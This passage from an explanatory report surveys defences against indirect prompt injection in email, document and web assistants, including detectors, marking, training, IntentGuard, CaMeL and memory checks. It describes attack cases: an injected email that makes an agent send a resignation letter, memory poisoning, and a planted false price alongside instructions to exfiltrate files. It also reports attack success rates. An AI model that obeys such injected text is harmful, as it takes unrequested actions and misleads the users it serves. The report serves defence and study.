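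A platform whose assistant has obeyed an injected instruction has no such plan to consult, because an outsider wrote the instruction and the assistant may not mention it. The platform would have to find the instruction in the report before an interface could show the donor that someone had tried to influence the summary.

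## Defences the platform can build

Besides looking for injected instructions, a platform can withhold text from the model, mark text as untrusted, train the model to ignore instructions in that text, check the answer, and limit what the answer can do. Google and Microsoft combine several of these defences because each one sometimes fails.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely to work from those that guarantee it will fail. A detector only makes an attack less likely to work, since it can miss an injected instruction. Software that never loads images from outside addresses guarantees that one kind of attack will fail, because the model can't change that rule. Microsoft prefers guarantees but can't always provide them, and it describes reliable detection of injected instructions as an open research problem.

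In June 2025 Google described five layers of protection for Gemini, besides training the model itself: detectors for malicious instructions, reminders to the model placed around the content, removal of suspicious links and outside images, confirmation of risky actions, and notices to users. Google expects these layers to push attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to spot, but not to stop every attack.

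### Controlling what the model receives

The most direct defence against hidden text is to give the model only the text a reader would see. Ordinary extraction software does not do this. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) reports that hidden text got through every extractor Saxton tried. A platform could render the page first and discard any text that is not visible.

This takes more computing than plain extraction. It would also remove the photo descriptions that authors write for blind readers, who use assistants too. Neither Google's account of its defence layers nor Microsoft's 2025 account mentions such a step, although it would address the mismatch behind most published demonstrations.

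Removing hidden text would not stop a visible instruction. Microsoft points out that injected instructions can appear even in plain text files, which have no formatting, as well as in images and audio.

A platform can also withhold whole messages. On 9 July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its email filter, Defender for Office 365, would look for emails with injected instructions and quarantine those it detected with the highest confidence. The feature is on by default, but only for organisations with certain licences. On 2 September Microsoft (2026) postponed the general release from September to early October.

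Microsoft says the filter acts before delivery, so a quarantined email can't reach any assistant. That avoids the problem Permiso found, where the same email produced different results in Outlook and Teams. But when the filter quarantines a genuine email by mistake, the recipient loses the email itself and not just its summary. Microsoft has a process for reporting such mistakes but gives no figure for how often they happen.

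A blunter control, which doesn't depend on detection, is to stop the assistant from using any email from outside the organisation. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a setting that does this for Copilot. In the article's test, a message from Google about payments stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The setting also covers emails that arrived before an administrator turned it on, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question.

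The block also stops Copilot from summarising what customers and suppliers write, which is often what an employee most wants help with. Even messages from a sister company count as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 account. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives. Microsoft leaves the block off by default, and its general release is due in late January 2027.

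The block checks the sender's domain, so it would presumably treat an outside message forwarded by a colleague as internal. It also does not cover shared documents, which outsiders may have written.

### Detecting instructions

If the platform lets the text through, a separate program can examine it before the model writes an answer. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) trained on known attacks in several languages. Google built its detectors from a catalogue of attacks, many of which outside researchers had reported for a reward.

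Assistants respond to detected injections in different ways. In Google's Gmail example, the detector discards the injected instruction and Gemini summarises the rest of the email. In its Docs example, Gemini gives no summary and displays a notice with a link to a help page. Microsoft says Copilot ignores instructions that it detects in documents, and in October 2025 it began to show these attempts to customers' security staff.

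The reader loses much less if the platform removes one passage than if it refuses to answer, but the detector has to find exactly where the instruction begins and ends. Refusing is safer, though the Copilot tests suggested that it may also lead the user to switch to another assistant.

Detection is difficult because ordinary documents contain many legitimate instructions. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a professor's email about how to submit homework. Saxton came across a software company's documentation with an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. A programmer might be happy for an assistant to follow that instruction.

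Injected instructions are also rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 emails contain an injected instruction, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 90 real cases and 999 harmless emails, so about 92% of its alarms will be false. A platform can reduce false alarms by acting only on the clearest cases, as Defender does, but it will then miss more of the real ones.

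David C warns against detectors that look for particular phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Trained classifiers are more flexible, but testers have defeated many published defences of all kinds by adapting their attacks to each one. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google considers baseline protections ineffective against such attacks. A detector's score against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who adapts.

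Microsoft lists manipulating content, as well as stealing data, among the aims of the attacks that Prompt Shields is meant to detect. But Prompt Shields scans for instructions, so it would probably miss the invented restaurant in the Cornell study.

### Marking content as untrusted

Marking leaves the text in place and tries to make its origin clear to the model. Microsoft calls its version Spotlighting, and it works in three ways:

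- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the document, so that every part of it looks different from the user's request.
- **Encoding** rewrites the document in a simple code that the model can read.

In each case, the platform uses its standing instructions to explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Google similarly surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore other instructions.

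Marking takes few resources and doesn't require the platform to decide in advance which sentences are suspicious. However, more thorough kinds of marking can make the document harder for the model to work with. Base64, one of the encodings Microsoft mentions, makes a text about a third longer, and a model that decodes it badly will write a worse summary. Microsoft acknowledges a trade-off between ease of use, protection and the quality of the result.

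Kang and colleagues tested a simple form of marking, in which they told a model which part of its input to obey and which part only to process. Standard attacks still succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 46.8% without the explanation. The researchers did not test Spotlighting, so their result doesn't show how well Microsoft's markings work.

All these methods depend on the model respecting the marks. Saxton objects that the model receives the platform's rule in the same input as the attacker's text. Marking also indicates only that the model should not obey the charity's report, and a model writing a summary must still judge how much of the report to believe.

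### Training the model to ignore instructions in content

Developers can train a model on examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response is to continue the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityWeek, Google has made the model more resistant by continually identifying new attacks and training it not to respond to them.

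*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google routinely catalogues attacks from its own testers, automated tests, outside researchers and public reports. Google generates variants of each attack, then uses some to retrain its defences and holds back others to test those defences. It also runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defence switched on.

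This comparison is the right way to measure a defence, since it separates the defence's effect from that of everything else in the product. But Google doesn't publish the results. Gavish writes that Gemini has become much better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no success rate from before or after the improvement.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for its web browser, which has an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on this agent. In one attack the model found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then used attacks like this to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it released to all users of the browser.

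Training of this kind probably helps less with slanted summaries, because an automated search needs a clear sign that an attack has worked. A resignation letter in the outbox is easier to detect than a summary that is slightly too kind to a charity. OpenAI designed its search to find attacks that cause harmful actions, such as sending emails and making bank transactions, and it reports nothing about the tone of summaries.

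Kang and colleagues add that training is costly and its effects are hard to interpret. Resistance to injection may also conflict with usefulness. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that as models get better at understanding context and following instructions, they become more open to injected instructions. This does not always hold, since the strongest models in the Wharton grading study resisted best.

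### Tracing an instruction to its source

Kang and colleagues propose IntentGuard, which reacts only to instructions that the model is about to follow. They argue that whether the model will follow a suspicious instruction matters more than whether one is present. An ordinary detector may flag the professor's homework instructions even if the model would only have summarised them.

It works with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer:

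1. IntentGuard steers the model to begin these steps with a list of the instructions it is going to follow, and to revise the list before answering.
2. A conventional program compares each listed instruction with the input and finds the passage it came from.
3. If that passage belongs to untrusted content, IntentGuard either asks the user for confirmation or blanks out the passage and runs the model again.

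The researchers tested the defence on two collections of tasks for AI agents. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and messaging systems, with 629 attack cases. The version of Mind2Web they used has 440 tasks on websites. They used two openly available models and allowed the attacker to know everything about the defence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

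| Test and model | Standard attacks, no defence | Standard attacks, IntentGuard | Strongest adaptive attacks, no defence | Strongest adaptive attacks, IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 46.8% | 4.3% | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 49.1% | 5.1% | 73.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 46.2% | 5.2% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 48.3% | 6.1% | 72.6% | 10.9% |

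PromptArmor, an earlier defence in which a language model filters out injected instructions, did much worse against adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, it cut the success rate of standard attacks to 25.9%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 65.9% of the time. The researchers ran PromptArmor on the same fairly small models, and a stronger model might have filtered better.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms when there was no attack, and the models completed as many of the users' tasks as before in all but one case, where the rate fell from 84% to 81%. Under attack, IntentGuard recovered only part of the lost performance. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B completed 77.3% of users' tasks in normal conditions. Under the strongest attacks, it completed 46.4% without a defence and 68.7% with IntentGuard.

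IntentGuard's weak point is that it relies on the model to list accurately what it is going to do, and it can't trace an instruction missing from that list. Under the strongest attacks on AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B carried out 10.9% of all instructions, including the users' own, without having listed them.

The tests also measured agents' actions rather than the fairness of their summaries. In principle, IntentGuard could catch an instruction to praise the charity's finances, because writing praise on request is following an instruction, but it could not catch a false figure that the model repeats without being told to.

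### Checking the answer, its links and its images

The platform can check the model's answer before displaying it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends a "critic agent" that audits inputs and outputs, and warns that additional checks cause delays, use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. A delay of a few seconds matters little for a report on suppliers, but more for a summary that should appear when the user opens an email.

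The check could catch added alerts and replaced facts. A program that compared Gibney's altered summaries with the visible invoice would not have found €46,200 in the invoice. The comparison has to use the visible text, because a checking model given the same extracted text as the first model would also receive the hidden facts and the injected instruction.

The omission in the charity's summary would be much harder to detect, because the figures are correct. The checker would have to work out that the trustees' warning on page 31 belonged in a short summary, which means doing the original task again.

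Google and Microsoft have gone further with links and images, where they can use fixed rules. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses. Google also checks links against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with the words "suspicious link removed". Microsoft stopped displaying certain untrusted links and images after an outside researcher showed that they could carry a user's private data to an attacker.

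The platform can block all outside images, whatever the model writes. To block suspicious links, it has to judge which ones are suspicious, and a scammer's new address may not yet look dangerous. Both rules can remove harmless content that the reader wanted. Neither affects plain text, such as the telephone number in the false Gemini alert.

Both companies also make the user approve some actions. Gemini may ask for confirmation before it deletes a calendar event, and Copilot in Outlook can draft an email but leaves the user to send it. A summary triggers no such request, because the assistant only writes text for the person who asked for it.

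### Memory and records

Assistants that remember things between conversations need another check. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which an assistant reads an instruction in a shared document but does not act on it immediately. Days later, something in an unrelated conversation triggers the instruction, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. Microsoft's classifiers therefore inspect content when Copilot is about to save it.

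Copilot's users can also view and delete what it has saved, and Microsoft advises them to look for entries they don't remember creating. A planted preference for a supplier may look just like one the user expressed, so both software and people may find it hard to recognise. A strict check would also reject preferences users wanted to keep.

Nobody has published a good measure of how well such checks work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across several sessions. Only one person, Chu, classified the papers. The survey also leaves out companies' internal tests, so Microsoft may know more than it has published.

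Keeping records helps people discover an attack, but doesn't prevent one. David C recommends storing enough information to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and writes. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit logs for 180 days or a year, depending on the licence. It also lets organisations retain prompts and answers, so an investigator could see the summary that an employee acted on. This creates a large store of private conversations, which also needs protection.

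### Protecting actions and protecting answers

The strongest published designs limit what the model can do after it has read untrusted content, rather than trying to make it immune to injection. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. David C describes it as one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. As Wen and colleagues describe it, CaMeL uses two language models. One reads the untrusted content but has no tools. The other plans and carries out the task, and receives only structured results that have passed a set of rules.

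AgentSys, designed by Wen and colleagues, takes a similar approach. Its main agent hands each piece of outside content to a separate worker. The worker can return only values in a format agreed beforehand, and ordinary software checks them. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time against the full design and 2.19% with isolation alone. Agents using AgentSys completed 64.36% of normal tasks, slightly more than undefended agents.

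These impressive results don't carry over to summaries. A format check works well when the agent needs a date or an email address, because it rejects a paragraph of instructions. A summary is free text, so the check can confirm only that it is text.

| What the assistant produces | What a fixed rule can ensure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A request to send an email | The user approves it first | The user approves without reading |
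| An image from an outside address | It does not load | The text around it is false |
| A date | It is a valid date | It is the wrong date |
| A summary | It is text of a suitable length | It is false, slanted or incomplete |

Some notation makes the underlying difference clearer. Let *q* be the user's request and *d* the document. In the simplest safe design, the assistant chooses its actions from the request alone:

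actions = *f*(*q*)

Nothing in *d* can then change what the assistant does. A summary must depend on both:

summary = *g*(*q*, *d*)

A rule that keeps the document from influencing the result is the right protection for actions, but it can't work for answers, because a summary that stayed the same whatever the document contained would be useless. A platform would need a rule that let the charity's accounts and the trustees' warning affect the summary but blocked the injected instruction, and no rule can do that without interpreting what the text means.

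Kang and colleagues likewise write that rule-based designs, including CaMeL, offer little protection against an attack that leaves the agent's actions and the flow of data unchanged. Such an attack could, for example, put misinformation or a phishing link into an email summary. They were promoting a rival defence, but the limitation follows from how the rules work.

David C draws an attractive principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should then be unable to do anything the stranger could not. But any stranger can write a misleading email, and a summariser with no privileges can still repeat its claims under the platform's name.

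Saxton's small test illustrates the gap. In September 2026 he published an invented council web page about bin collections that listed a year's subscription at £52. He planted six instructions for AI assistants in the page. Five were to take actions, such as running a command or emailing his configuration files to an outside address. The sixth was to tell him that the subscription was free.

Four of the six instructions reached the model, including the one about the price. Saxton asked his own system about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands and send email. All three answers gave the correct price and identified the four instructions as untrusted. Afterwards he found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

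Saxton's system also has a gate outside the model. Once a part of the system has read a web page, the gate blocks that part from writing files, sending messages or running programs. The gate never had to act in this test. If the model had obeyed the injected instructions, the gate would have stopped those actions but let the false subscription price through, because it does not restrict what the model tells the user. Saxton regards a model's refusal as a behaviour and not a control, but it was his only protection against the false price.

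Three answers from one home system are weak evidence of how often a model would resist injected instructions, but they show which defence each instruction would have faced.

Microsoft's policy on vulnerabilities reflects the same division. In its 2025 account, Microsoft notes that the purpose of giving text to a model is to influence the answer, so it treats an injected instruction as a vulnerability only if it affects security, such as by leaking data or causing an unintended action. This rule is sensible for deciding which reports to treat as emergencies, but it means that the guaranteed protections mostly cover data and actions, while the accuracy of a summary depends on detectors, markings and training. Microsoft hired an outside company, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot, and still tells users to apply their own judgement to its answers.

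### Solved or only reduced

Security officials and AI companies broadly agree that nobody has solved prompt injection. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that acts for someone else and that an attacker can trick into using its powers for the wrong person. Programmers can fix this flaw in a conventional program, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model, so they should reduce the chance and impact of an attack, mainly with limits outside the model. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

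OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, in December 2025. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes guarantees difficult. But it was optimistic that constant testing and retraining could keep lowering the risk. Its long-term goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. In April 2026 Gavish wrote for Google that the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on" from.

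These companies' admissions that they don't have a solution are fairly credible. Because they sell assistants, they benefit if customers regard the remaining failures as unavoidable, but they would benefit more from announcing a solution. Outside specialists largely agreed with them in the autumn of 2026. Boero (2026) interviewed five experts at a French cybersecurity conference for *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* and reported that even the best models could not yet fend off the attack.

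Researchers who work on system design are more ambitious. The CaMeL paper is titled *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Microsoft describes its experimental system, FIDES, as a way to prevent indirect prompt injection in agents with certainty. FIDES tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts its use based on that origin. Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. A design that guarantees no email from a stranger will ever cause a payment completely solves a real problem, but the stranger can still influence a summary.

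The history of SQL injection gives more reason for hope, although the comparison is weak at a crucial point because language models lack the separation of commands from data that protects databases. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Better defaults and programming methods achieved this after about a decade of data leaks. David C tells the story as a warning that companies may again build first and secure later, but it also shows that an industry can nearly eliminate an attack that once seemed to be everywhere.

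Even a model with that separation would have to work out what the user had authorised, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails showed, and false or one-sided content can mislead without containing any instruction. The pessimists therefore have the better case that the problem will never be solved, although the results for the strongest models in the Wharton study show that it is not always dangerous. A platform that adds detection, marking and a check against the visible text should do better than one that relies on the model alone.

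David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A platform could apply this to individual features. It might keep summarising newsletters, where a rare false sentence does little harm, but show donors a charity's accounts and the trustees' warning instead of judging whether its finances are sound.
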